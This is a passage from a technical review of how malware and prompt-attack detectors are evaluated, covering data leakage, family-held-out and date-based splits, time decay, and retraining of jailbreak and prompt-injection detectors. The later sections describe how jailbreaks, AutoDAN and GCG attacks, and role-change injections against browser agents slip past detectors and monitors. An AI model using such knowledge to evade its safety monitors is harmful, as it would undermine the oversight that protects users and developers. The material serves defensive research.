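Other studies of Android malware have found more inflation. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, removed test apps whose representation was identical or nearly identical to a training app's. This lowered the scores and in one case reversed the ranking of two models. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) reports that filtering out very similar samples removed almost half of the malware in its dataset, and that most detectors then scored lower. Both studies compared the inputs the models receive, which is a stricter check than comparing code files.

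Even a perfect version of Zhao and colleagues' experiment would leave variants of the same families on both sides of the split, because it removes only duplicates. A detector that keeps its score without the duplicates doesn't depend on copies, but it may still depend on having trained on the same families.

### What happens when whole malware families are withheld?

Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, measured how well a detector trained on one malware family finds others. They took 10,000 samples from each of 184 families and set aside 2,000 from each family for testing. For each family, they trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on the remaining 8,000 samples and an equal number of harmless files. They then measured each trained detector's recall on all 184 families.

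The results form a 184 × 184 matrix $M$, where $M_{ij}$ is the recall on family $j$ of a detector trained only on family $i$. The diagonal entries measure how well a detector recognises new samples from the family it was trained on, and the off-diagonal entries measure how well it recognises other families.

Training on some malware families barely helped the detector recognize the others. Patel and colleagues trained MalConv on the ten families that had given the lowest average recall on other families when used for training. It caught nearly 100% of the test samples from those ten families and almost none from the other 174. A developer with only those ten families would see nearly perfect recall on a random split, even though the detector missed almost all other malware.

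The researchers used the matrix to build test sets of a chosen difficulty. They picked a target recall $\tau$ and searched for ten training families and ten different test families such that

$$|M_{ij} - \tau| \le \varepsilon$$

for every training family $i$ and test family $j$. The targets were 0.9 for an easy split, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.25 for a hard one. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ started at 0.05, and the search loosened it if it couldn't find enough families. They made ten splits at each level and tested four detectors on them.

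| Detector | Normal test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.64% | 99.08% | 90.80% | 72.80% |
| Byte sequences | 94.87% | 79.48% | 66.06% | 58.52% |
| MalConvGCT | 93.29% | 83.43% | 61.51% | 33.49% |
| MalConv | 91.14% | 85.88% | 63.81% | 44.73% |

Patel and colleagues label these figures as accuracy, but the ones for the harder splits look more like recall. Half the files in each dataset are harmless, so a detector that labeled every file harmless would still be 50% accurate. MalConvGCT, a later version of MalConv, scored well below 50%.

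XGBoost, which builds many decision trees from a program's features, was the best detector at every level. It fell 0.36% short of a perfect score on the normal test and 27.2% short on the hard splits. The matrix used to choose the families came from MalConv, a weaker detector, so families that are hard for a weak detector tend to be hard for a stronger one too.

The splits also changed the ranking of the weaker detectors. MalConvGCT beat MalConv by about two points on the normal test but did worse on all three kinds of family-held-out split. A developer who relied on the normal test to choose between them for use on new families could have picked the wrong one.

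These splits can't show how much recall a detector will lose in use, because Patel and colleagues chose the families to produce a target recall. The same 184 families gave XGBoost a loss of 0.6, 8.8 or 26.8 points, depending mainly on the target. Attackers don't choose new families to match any of these targets. The training sets were also unrealistically small, since a company would normally train on far more than ten families.

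Patel and colleagues instead wanted to test whether a new version of a detector is better than the old one. When a detector already scores 99.64%, this requires an enormous test set. Harder splits leave more room for improvement, so a smaller test set can detect it. Splits of similar difficulty are useful for this, even if their average difficulty doesn't match that of future malware.

### Withheld families that nobody chose for difficulty

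Dambra and colleagues provide a better estimate of how much performance drops on new families. They trained detectors on Windows malware from 670 families and tested them on 18,000 samples from 1,500 others. They had left the test families out of the training data because they couldn't collect 100 samples of each, not because a detector had failed on them. The test families are therefore rarer than the training families. However, every sample had been flagged by at least 20 antivirus engines, so the samples may be easier to detect than malware that has just appeared.

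With static features, which describe the file without running it, recall fell from 95.7% in cross-validation to 81.5% on the unseen families. With dynamic features, which record what the program does when it runs, recall was 89.2% in cross-validation and 89.8% on the unseen families. A random split would have favoured the static detector, even though the dynamic one was better at catching new families. Dambra and colleagues suggest that new malware can have unfamiliar code and still behave in familiar ways.

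The static detector did better, however, on another 16,500 malicious files to which antivirus engines gave only generic names. It caught 94.3% of them, while the dynamic detector caught 80.5%. Some of these files may belong to families in the training data, so they are a less clear test of new families.

The mix of families in the training data also mattered. Dambra and colleagues trained another static detector on the same 670 families, but with very unequal numbers of samples, including a single sample for 29% of the families. It caught only 65.3% of the malware from unseen families, compared with 81.5% for the detector trained on balanced families. Cross-validation did not reveal this gap, because the unbalanced detector's recall there was 96.0%, slightly higher than the balanced detector's 95.7%. The imbalance may not explain the whole gap, since the unequal training set also had less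 than a third as much malware.

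## How fast do detectors lose accuracy as attacks change?

Time decay is the drop in a fixed detector's performance as its inputs change, and measuring it requires examples with known dates. A test that withholds whole families from malware collected in a single week can show how a detector handles new families, but not how quickly new ones arrive.

The recall formula for known and new families also describes time decay if each quantity can vary with the time $t$ since training ended:

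$$R(t) = (1-u(t))\,R_{\text{known}}(t) + u(t)\,R_{\text{new}}(t).$$

Recall usually falls as $u(t)$, the share of attacks from unseen families, grows. It can also fall while $u(t)$ stays the same, because attackers keep rewriting old malware and prompts. Harmless inputs change too, which can raise the false positive rate.

### How a random split trains on the future

Suppose a malware dataset covers 2014 to 2018 and includes a family that first appeared in June 2017. A detector trained at the end of 2014 would have had no examples of this family. Ten-fold cross-validation, however, trains the detector on about 90% of the family's samples before testing it on the rest. It also trains the detector on apps released in 2018 before testing it on apps from 2014. Nobody could have built such a detector before the end of 2018, when most of the attacks in its test would already have been old.

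Kan and colleagues measured how much this matters in a study first published in 2019 and later extended to 259,230 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2018. About 10% of the apps in each month are malware. They labeled an app malicious if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a scanning service, flagged it, and harmless if none did. They excluded apps flagged by one to three engines.

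They tested two published detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin. Drebin (also the name of a malware collection) gives a weight to each feature of an app, such as a permission it requests, and adds up the weights. DeepDrebin feeds the same features into a neural network.

In ten-fold cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When the researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next four years, F1 was 0.47 for Drebin and 0.36 for DeepDrebin. Most of the errors were missed malware. Over the 48 test months, Drebin's precision averaged 0.75 but its recall only 0.39, so it missed about three in five malicious apps.

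The 0.36 figure may be too low. Elsewhere in the same study, DeepDrebin's monthly F1 averages 0.49 over the same four years, and its reported error counts imply an overall F1 of about 0.44. The difference may come from a separate training run. Even 0.49 would be a large drop from 0.84.

The two settings also use different amounts of training data, about 58,000 apps from 2014 versus about 233,000 in each round of cross-validation. The smaller training set could explain some of the drop, but it can't explain why performance kept falling during testing. Drebin's average F1 fell from 0.75 in the first three test months to 0.31 in months 25 to 27, while the training set stayed the same. The amount of data could matter most for the difference between 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.75 in those first three months.

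### Conditions for a fair test over time

Kan and colleagues propose three constraints on how testers divide their data. The simplest is that every training example must be older than every test example. For a training example $s_i$ and a test example $s_j$,

$$\text{time}(s_i) < \text{time}(s_j).$$

This prevents the error described above, in which a detector learns from attacks that didn't yet exist.

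Malware and harmless apps must also come from the same period within each part of the test, and the same should hold for the training data. Researchers often take the two from different sources, and the malware may then be several years older. A detector trained on such data can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by treating any app that uses a recently added Android function as harmless.

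Mismatched periods can also lower the score. When Kan and colleagues took malware and harmless apps from different periods, Drebin's F1 was 0.30, compared with 0.47 when the periods matched. A shortcut based on an app's age may well fail when the ages in the test differ from those in training.

The remaining constraint is that the test data must contain about the same share of malware as real use, because F1 depends on that share. When researchers raised the share of malware in the test from 10% to 90% by removing only harmless apps, the F1 of a version of Drebin trained on 90% malware rose from 0.39 to 0.80.

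The right share of malware in a test set depends on where the detector will run. Estimates for Android apps range from about 6% to 16%, but among files that people download to their computers, malware can be the majority. Only the test set has to match this share, and a developer may train on any mix that works. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data to 95%, the detector's average recall rose from 0.39 to 0.75 and its precision fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

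All three constraints depend on accurate dates, and different kinds of timestamp record different events in an app's history, as *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) points out.

### Area under time

A single F1 for four years of data doesn't show when the detector failed. Kan and colleagues therefore compute the metric separately for each test period, usually a month, and summarise the results as the area under time. If $m_k$ is the value in period $k$ and there are $N$ periods,

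$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{m_k + m_{k+1}}{2}.$$

Area under time is the area under a line that joins a detector's monthly scores, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45. The mean of these averages, 0.60, is the detector's area under time.

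The ordinary average of these four values is also 0.60. The area and the average can differ because the area gives the first and last months half the weight of the others, but over 48 months the difference is usually small.

The area under time is an average, so it doesn't show whether F1 rose or fell. A detector whose F1 stayed at 0.60 or improved from 0.40 to 0.80 would get the same result as the one in the example. Results for shorter periods are more informative, so the table gives the area under time for each year after training.

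| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Most of the loss came between the first and third years. The decline was uneven even within a year. Drebin's three-month average fell from 0.55 in July to September 2018 to 0.14 in October to December.

The length of the test can also change which detector looks better. DeepDrebin had the higher area under time over the first two years, 0.64 against 0.61, but the two detectors were almost equal over all four years. The 2019 version of the study covered only 2014 to 2016 and suggested that deep learning resisted decay better. Kan and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after testing on the longer period.

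### Decay in other malware data

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) cover a much longer period in *LAMDA*, a benchmark of just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with no data for 2015. It includes 1,380 malware families and over 150,000 malicious apps without a family label. The researchers trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, but kept the last month of each year for testing. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

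| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector went from missing about one in 60 malicious apps to missing more than half, while its false alarms became slightly rarer. A company that tracked only complaints about false alarms would not have noticed the decline.

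F1 also fell unevenly here. It dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. The class ratio may explain part of this. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps but couldn't find enough malware for 2017 or for 2023 onwards, and the smaller share of malware would lower F1 in those years.

The ratio can't explain everything, because the share of malware that the detector missed also rose suddenly. That share averaged 50.5% over 2016 and 2017, with a standard deviation of about 31 points. Because the average covers only two years, these figures imply that the detector missed roughly 20% in 2016 and 80% in 2017.

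Equal class sizes also make the starting F1 higher than it would be in use. If only 10% of the samples were malware, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of about 88% instead of 97.5%.

Haque and colleagues repeated the experiment on API Graph, an older Android dataset that covers 2012 to 2018. LightGBM's F1 was 86.0% in the first test year and 66.8% in the next, and it averaged 68.2% over the remaining four. The decline seems milder than on LAMDA, but some decay had probably already happened by the first test, because the detector was trained on data from 2012 and tested on data from 2013. It missed 22% of the malware in that first test. In the following year it missed 48%, about the same as on LAMDA in 2016 and 2017.

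Two studies from 2026 find similar drops on Android, but their results for one detector differ with the details of the test. In *Moirae* (2026), the detector CL-Malware was trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. Its accuracy was 92.5% on apps from 2017 and 61.5% on apps from 2021. *MARD* (2026) reports an accuracy of 71.4% for the same detector for 2021, about ten points higher. In that study, regular updates helped CL-Malware keep its F1 at about 90% until 2019, but its performance declined after 2020.

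Detectors often lose accuracy more slowly on other platforms. Kan and colleagues trained a Windows detector on the first three months of 2017 and tested it on the next 21 months. Its area under time for F1 was 0.80. The main drop came in January 2018. The dataset's compilers had deliberately included harder malware from that year, so the result may overstate natural decay. In *AsmRAG* (2026), which used newer files, a standard Windows detector had an F1 of 0.948 on files from June to September 2023 and 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. A detector of malicious PDF files scored 0.97 in Kan and colleagues' study, but that test lasted only ten weeks.

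Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, so malware for them changes more slowly too. The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. In Larson and Leach's MOTIF experiment, accuracy at naming the family of a Windows program was less than half as high on newer samples as on a random split.

Some malware contains an algorithm that generates domain names, so that it can still reach its operators after defenders block some of them. *DRIFT* (2026) trained three detectors of such domains on data from one year and tested them on later years, up to 2025. The share of malicious domains the detectors missed rose sharply as the gap between training and testing widened. A detector can learn the output of one version of the algorithm very well and still fail when malware authors replace that version.

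### Old families change too

New malware families explain only part of the loss in accuracy, because existing families also change. Haque and colleagues found ten families that were present every year from 2013 to 2024. Most had fairly stable features, but three changed a great deal, particularly around 2017 and 2018. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) reports that when decision trees were trained on successive periods, their rules for recognising a Windows malware family changed as the family evolved.

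In the formula, $u(t)$ can rise over time and $R_{\text{known}}(t)$ can fall. Withholding whole families from training lets a developer estimate $R_{\text{new}}$ at one moment, but the developer would need dated samples of the same family to learn how long training on it remains useful.

### How much does retraining recover?

The obvious response to decay is to retrain the detector on newer data. Kan and colleagues simulated this by updating both detectors every month of the four-year test. In one version, they added all of the previous month's apps with their correct labels. In others, they added only the apps the detector was least certain about, which would reduce the work for human analysts. The table shows the area under time for F1.

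| Apps added each month | Labels needed over four years | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Most uncertain 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Most uncertain 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Most uncertain 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, achieved nearly half the gain from labelling all of them. Those 1,993 apps increased the training set by less than 4%, yet F1 rose by at least 13 points. The age of the original training data was evidently a bigger problem than its amount.

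Full retraining brought both detectors close to their cross-validation scores of 0.85 and 0.84. Kan and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit. Retraining this way would mean labelling about 138 samples a day, and they cite an estimate that an average company can label 80. Antivirus verdicts can take about a year to settle, so a company retraining every month would also have less reliable labels than the researchers had.

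A detector can also set uncertain apps aside for a person to check. This raised Drebin's area under time only to 0.54, with 29,391 apps set aside. DeepDrebin improved more, to 0.61, with 35,127 set aside. An analyst who checked that many apps could instead have labelled most of those needed for the 25% version of retraining, which worked better for both detectors.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Prompt attacks have a much shorter history. Piet and colleagues built JailbreaksOverTime from 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that Peng and colleagues also used.

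About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from just 76 exploits on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues had no record of how often people used each exploit, so they estimated it from archived vote counts. For each day in the period, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. On average, they weighted half of the draws by an exploit's total votes, to represent novices who choose something well known. They weighted the rest by how fast the votes were rising, to represent experienced users who follow trends. They then paired each jailbreak with a different harmful request. The researchers found the other 900 jailbreaks in a collection from online forums and similar sites and checked them by hand.

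By the end, the detector trained only on the first month missed 5.5% of jailbreaks instead of 0.2%, but it still caught most of them. Popular exploits stay in use for months, and the detector only had to recognise them with a new request attached.

The small number of exploits also makes the result uncertain. If the jailbreaks are spread evenly across months, the final month has about 390, so a 5.5% miss rate is about 20 missed prompts. One or two new exploits could account for all of these misses, and a different set of exploits could have produced a much smaller or larger increase.

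### Can a detector retrain on its own labels?

Piet and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of human labelling, so they had the detector label its own training data. It works like this:

1. Train a detector on a first month of prompts labelled by people.
2. Use it to classify the prompts that arrive in the following week.
3. Add those prompts to the training set, treating the detector's answers as correct.
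4. Train a new detector on the enlarged set, and repeat every week.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole test. A detector retrained weekly on its own labels missed 0.3%, the same as one retrained on correct labels.

This can work because exploits change gradually. If the detector recognises a slightly altered jailbreak, even with low confidence, the prompt enters the training set as an attack. The next detector then recognises that jailbreak more easily and can recognise the next variant too. But if the detector misses the jailbreak, the prompt enters the training set as harmless, and retraining reinforces the mistake.

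The method did much worse with less initial data or less frequent updates. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed. The false positive rate is 0.1% in the first row and 0.3% in the others, because a detector that started with one week of labels and retrained on its own could not reach 0.1%.

| Initial labels | Retraining | No updates | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
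| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

With one week of initial labels and an allowed false positive rate of 1%, the detector retrained on its own labels missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 2.0% for the detector that was never retrained. Retraining on correct labels worked well in every setting, so errors in the detector's own labels must have caused the difference.

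When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector on only the most uncertain half of the data, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, again slightly more than without updates. Choosing uncertain examples had worked for Kan and colleagues, probably because they gave the uncertain apps correct labels. Piet and colleagues used the detector's own labels, which are least reliable for uncertain examples.

### What happens when the change is sudden?

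Piet and colleagues limited their data to handwritten, single-message jailbreaks that work with many different requests. They also tested the weekly retrained detector on very different attacks from AutoDAN and GCG, two algorithms that search for text that makes a model comply. Among attacks that produced a harmful answer, the detector caught 10% of AutoDAN's and 14% of GCG's. A detector with this recall would label most of these attacks harmless and then train on those incorrect labels.

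They therefore built a second system, called active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does. It examines only prompts that have already led to a harmful answer. A language model separates the possible exploit from the request, and the system combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each asking for a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

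Active monitoring caught 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of successful GCG attacks. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, performing worse than the retrained detector. It also acts only after the model has produced a harmful answer, so its main use is to find examples for the next round of training.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect new kinds of attack without waiting for harmful answers. Its monitor compares the language model's internal representation of each prompt with stored examples from every known attack method. For each method, it calculates roughly what share of the stored examples are at least as unusual as the new prompt. A very small share is evidence that the prompt didn't come from that method.

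The monitor averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and finds the known attack method that fits best. If even the best fit is poor three times in a row, the monitor raises an alarm and sends the prompts that follow to a stricter review. This detected 45.8% of the new attack methods in the researchers' tests. A version that used the whole history of prompts detected 64.8%, but old prompts could affect its decisions for longer after attackers switched methods.

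The test assumed a stream of attack prompts, with many in a row from the same method. A few new attacks scattered among thousands of ordinary messages would be harder to notice. Still, such an alarm could alert a developer to stop trusting a detector's own labels and ask people to check them.

Some newer systems update themselves in other ways. The commercially used detector in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) went through six rounds of updates, each after the system confirmed a new jailbreak or category of harm. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) adds missed attacks and material it collects from the web to a store of examples. Its average detection rate reached 80% after 90 adversarial prompts. Like retraining, both methods depend on a person or system noticing what the detector missed.

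### Dated prompt attacks since 2023

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more recent data on prompt injection in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected web pages visited between September 2025 and September 2026 by a browser agent, an AI system that reads and acts on web pages. They dated 30,552 distinct injections and classified each by attack type, position on the page and goal.

| Period | Distinct injections | Combinations not seen before |
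|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 |
| October–December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 |
| January–March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 |
| April–June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 |

New combinations of type, position and goal kept appearing, but more slowly after the first few months. This slowdown is expected, because almost every combination is new when a collection begins. The share of injections that try to give the agent a different role also rose, from 21.4% in late 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026.

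These counts don't measure the rate of decay. A new combination can be a familiar attack in a different part of the page, which a detector might catch easily. $u(t)$ also depends on how many injections used the new combinations, which the counts don't show. And the collection could miss the most unfamiliar attacks, because its pages were selected using an existing classifier and a list of text patterns.

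Chen and colleagues note that the dates let researchers test detectors on attacks from after a chosen cutoff. Their main results give one score for the whole test set, so they don't show whether a detector trained on injections from 2025 would still work in September 2026.

### Does the experience with malware apply to prompts?

Prompt-attack detectors should decay for some of the same reasons as malware detectors. Attackers in both fields reuse code or text that works, and they have a reason to change it once defenders respond. Piet and colleagues observe that successful jailbreaks evolved as companies trained their models to resist the existing ones. Reuse also explains why a few fresh examples can restore so much performance, as when labelling 1% of new apps helped Drebin and one example of each jailbreak strategy helped the detector in Peng and colleagues' rapid response experiment.

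The speed of decay is harder to transfer from malware detectors to prompt detectors. Drebin recognises a fixed list of features, and it can't use an Android function that didn't exist when it was trained. Most prompt detectors start from a language model trained on a large part of the internet, so they may recognise a new wording of an old idea. That training text may also have included descriptions of the attacks in the test. Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model that Meta released in September 2024, nine months after the last jailbreak in their data. The detector's labelled training data ended in the first month, but the underlying model's training text probably included later material. The measured rise in missed jailbreaks may therefore understate how quickly a detector loses performance on attacks that are also new to its underlying model.

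The same problem affects a recent malware result in *Moirae*, which describes a system that uses language models to analyse Android apps without training on labelled examples. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while older detectors declined. The language models are almost certainly newer than the apps and may have learned from published analyses of the same malware. That knowledge is useful against malware still in circulation, but it won't include next year's malware. Recall also fell to about 77% on the 2021 apps, which the researchers attribute to malicious behaviour that didn't occur while the apps ran in the test.

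Family labels also make the comparison harder. Antivirus companies often give malware families conflicting names, but researchers have tools for reconciling them, which allowed Haque and colleagues to follow ten families over more than a decade. Prompts have no comparable naming system, and in Shire and Kim's benchmark, people applying the same written definitions disagreed about one prompt in five. This makes it hard to tell whether a prompt detector is failing on new families or on new versions of old ones.

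The short record may be the biggest obstacle to measuring how fast detectors lose accuracy. JailbreaksOverTime covers ten months and *BrowseSafe++* just over a year, compared with twelve years for LAMDA. Drebin's average F1 was 0.75 in the first three months after training and 0.74 in both of the next two quarters. Nine months of measurements would therefore have shown almost no decay, but by the third year its F1 had fallen to 0.39.

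## Can splits by family or by date mislead too?

Withholding attack families or splitting by date usually gives a more realistic score than a random split does. But the score still depends on decisions that testers rarely report, such as which families to withhold, which date to assign to each example and which cutoff date to use.

### Two datasets from the same years

*Beyond the TESSERACT* compares two collections of Android apps, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both cover 2014 to 2018 and meet Kan and colleagues' constraints on dates and the share of malware. Transcendent has the same size, period and labelling rule as the data Kan and colleagues used.

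The researchers trained five detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on the following four years. All five had higher F1 scores on APIGraph than on Transcendent. The strongest detector, HCC, had an area under time of 0.84 on APIGraph and about 0.46 on Transcendent. A developer with only one of these datasets would think HCC either ages well or is nearly useless after a few years, depending on which one they had.

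To see how the malware differed, the researchers measured family overlap, the share of test malware whose family also occurs in the training data. If $D$ is the test malware, $D_{\text{ref}}$ the training malware, $x$ an app and $y$ its family, then

$$\Phi(D, D_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : y = y' \text{ for some } (x',y') \in D_{\text{ref}}\}|}{|D|}.$$

Suppose the training data contains families A, B and C, and the test set contains ten malicious apps: six from A, one from B and three from a new family, D. Seven of the ten belong to known families, so the overlap is 70%. The overlap equals $1 - v$ in the earlier error formula, where $v$ is the share of test attacks from unseen families.

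In Transcendent, new families steadily replaced the old ones over the test years, while APIGraph showed no clear trend. This difference probably explains part of the gap in scores, although the researchers didn't isolate its effect.

Family overlap is easy to calculate before training a model, but it counts apps, not families. If 90 of 100 test apps come from one family in the training data and the other ten from ten new families, the overlap is 90% even though ten of the eleven families are new. It also counts any app from a family in the training data as known, however much its code has changed.

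### Which date does an app have?

An Android app has several dates. Its creation date comes from the file that contains its code. Attackers can easily change this date, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. The publication date is when someone uploaded the app to a market such as Google Play. A third-party date is when a service first received the app, such as when someone submitted it to VirusTotal or the research archive AndroZoo downloaded it.

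These dates can be years apart because criminals republish old malware. If a criminal republishes a 2015 app in 2018, its creation date is still 2015, but a scanner has to detect it in 2018.

The Transcendent dataset was built using creation dates, so the contents of such a dataset depend on when someone collects it. Researchers rebuilt Transcendent from AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and in May 2025, drawing three samples each time with the same date range and the same amount of malware per month. The 2025 samples had higher family overlap in 2017 and 2018. If two testers followed the same rules for the same period, the one who collected later would therefore probably get an easier test.

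Third-party services can also date the same app differently. For about 430,000 apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023, the researchers checked whether other services placed the same apps in the same months. On a similarity scale where 1 means perfect agreement, AndroZoo's yearly averages for malware were between 0.58 and 0.71, but VirusTotal's were only between 0.14 and 0.23. APIGraph uses VirusTotal's dates. A split that puts all the training apps before the test apps by one kind of date can therefore mix them up by another.

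*Beyond the TESSERACT* recommends using publication dates to estimate how a detector would do in a particular market. Dates in prompt collections are similarly ambiguous, since a jailbreak that researchers found in June may have been circulating since March.

### Temporal luck

Even with good dates, the result depends on the date chosen for the split. The researchers call this temporal luck. They trained each detector on one year of data and tested it on the next, then moved both windows forward by a year. The table gives the area under time for F1 on Transcendent for four of the detectors.

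| Detector | 2014, tested on 2015 | 2015, tested on 2016 | 2016, tested on 2017 | 2017, tested on 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

DeepDrebin scored 0.55 or 0.82 depending on the year, although each test began immediately after training and lasted twelve months. MalScan had the highest score of the four in the last column and the lowest in the first two. Someone who ran only the 2018 test could have published a claim that MalScan improves on Drebin, even though Drebin beat it by 10 to 33 points in the other years.

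All five detectors had steadier scores on APIGraph, though the standard deviation for MalScan and RAMDA was still 0.09. In the 2018 test, RAMDA scored lower on APIGraph (0.59) than on Transcendent (0.74), the reverse of the usual pattern.

The researchers propose reporting the mean and standard deviation over all these splits, and they call the mean the average area under time. Averaging makes it harder for a detector to benefit from one lucky year, but it can still hide differences between years. Drebin's lead over DeepDrebin in the table, 0.72 to 0.70, comes almost entirely from the 2017 test. The average also rests on only four values, which aren't independent because the test data for one split is the training data for the next. When two detectors have similar averages, the researchers want testers to publish the yearly results as well, which seems wise.

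### What a date split leaves in place

A date split doesn't remove shortcuts that stay the same over time. Nearly all the harmless apps in APIGraph were available on Google Play, while about 82% of the malware came from VirusShare, a malware archive. A detector could do well by recognising where an app came from.

The researchers tested how strong this kind of shortcut can be, using random samples instead of a date split. They trained Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other markets. Its F1 was 0.90 on a test with the same arrangement, but fell to 0.08 when they swapped the markets. Malware made up a tenth of the test apps, so flagging every app would have scored 0.18. When both kinds of app came from Google Play in training and testing, Drebin scored 0.78.

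The labelling rule also affects scores. APIGraph counts an app as malware if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, which favours malware that is already easy to recognise. When the researchers collected a similar dataset with a threshold of two engines, HCC's area under time fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and from 0.84 to 0.68 over the last 18 months of the test. Changing the threshold on Transcendent made no clear difference, so the labelling rule explains only some of the gap between the two datasets.

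*Beyond the TESSERACT* makes five recommendations, on timestamps, repeated date splits, markets, the VirusTotal threshold and dataset size. The researchers reviewed 527 papers and found 42 Android malware datasets. Of these, 40 (95%) violated at least three of the recommendations, and the creators of only seven had tried more than one date split. The recommendations were new, and breaking one may do little harm, so this doesn't mean that 95% of the datasets give inflated scores. For example, a threshold of four engines counts as a violation but hardly affected the results on Transcendent.

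A date split can also leave every attack family in both the training and test sets. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) used five days of recorded traffic to train three network-attack detectors on the earliest 70% of each family and test them on the latest 30%. They caught between 96.2% and 99.8% of the attacks. Zaro then kept the date split but left one of the six families out of training at a time, and average recall on the missing family was 69.6%, 37.2% and 18.2% for the three detectors. The date split alone had tested the detectors only on later examples of familiar attacks, and five days of traffic could provide little more than that.

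### When a family-held-out score is too high

Withholding families can solve that problem only if the withheld families differ from the ones that remain. The 99.98% recall that Nayan and colleagues reported for their detector of prompt-leakage attacks is a good case to examine.

Their system, AdvGuard, links each message in a session to the most similar earlier message if the two are similar enough. The links form a graph, and a classifier then predicts whether the graph is an attack. Each withheld-family test used about 2,000 graphs, half of them attacks. Recall was 99.90% for one family and 100% for the other three.

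AdvGuard did worse in tests that weren't designed to withhold a family. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attack messages into streams in which 90% of messages were harmless, recall ranged from 91.1% to 100%, and the false positive rate reached 3.4%. New families should be harder to detect than familiar ones, so the withheld-family test was probably easier in some other way. Perhaps it gave the classifier complete graphs, whereas AdvGuard had to assemble the graphs itself in the mixed streams.

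The four families may also resemble one another. One relies on paraphrasing, one on optimisation, one on an attacking agent and one on random mutation, but all four can produce long series of related messages. AdvGuard's graph classifier receives only the links between messages and how similar the linked messages are, so attacks with quite different wording could give it almost the same input. If they do, withholding a family did not test the classifier on a new pattern. Nayan and colleagues expect more difficulty with very short sessions and with attackers who vary their style widely. A tester could check whether the families are alike by comparing their graphs, or could withhold an attack that uses a few unrelated questions.

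The researchers divided the harmless prompts into separate training, validation and test sets, apparently from one common pool. The classifier may therefore have trained on harmless graphs from every source in the test set, which would make false alarms easier to avoid. Withholding a source of harmless prompts along with each attack family would show whether this matters.

None of these possible explanations is an established flaw. AdvGuard may have found a pattern that most repeated extraction attempts share, in which case the high score is accurate for attacks of that kind.

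Other splits can mislead too if the withheld data resembles the training data. Two of Zaro's six families are denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, and distributed denial-of-service attacks, which do the same from many machines. Withholding one of these families leaves similar attacks in the training data. Fomin warns that leaving out one dataset at a time understates the performance loss in real use when the datasets share a methodology.

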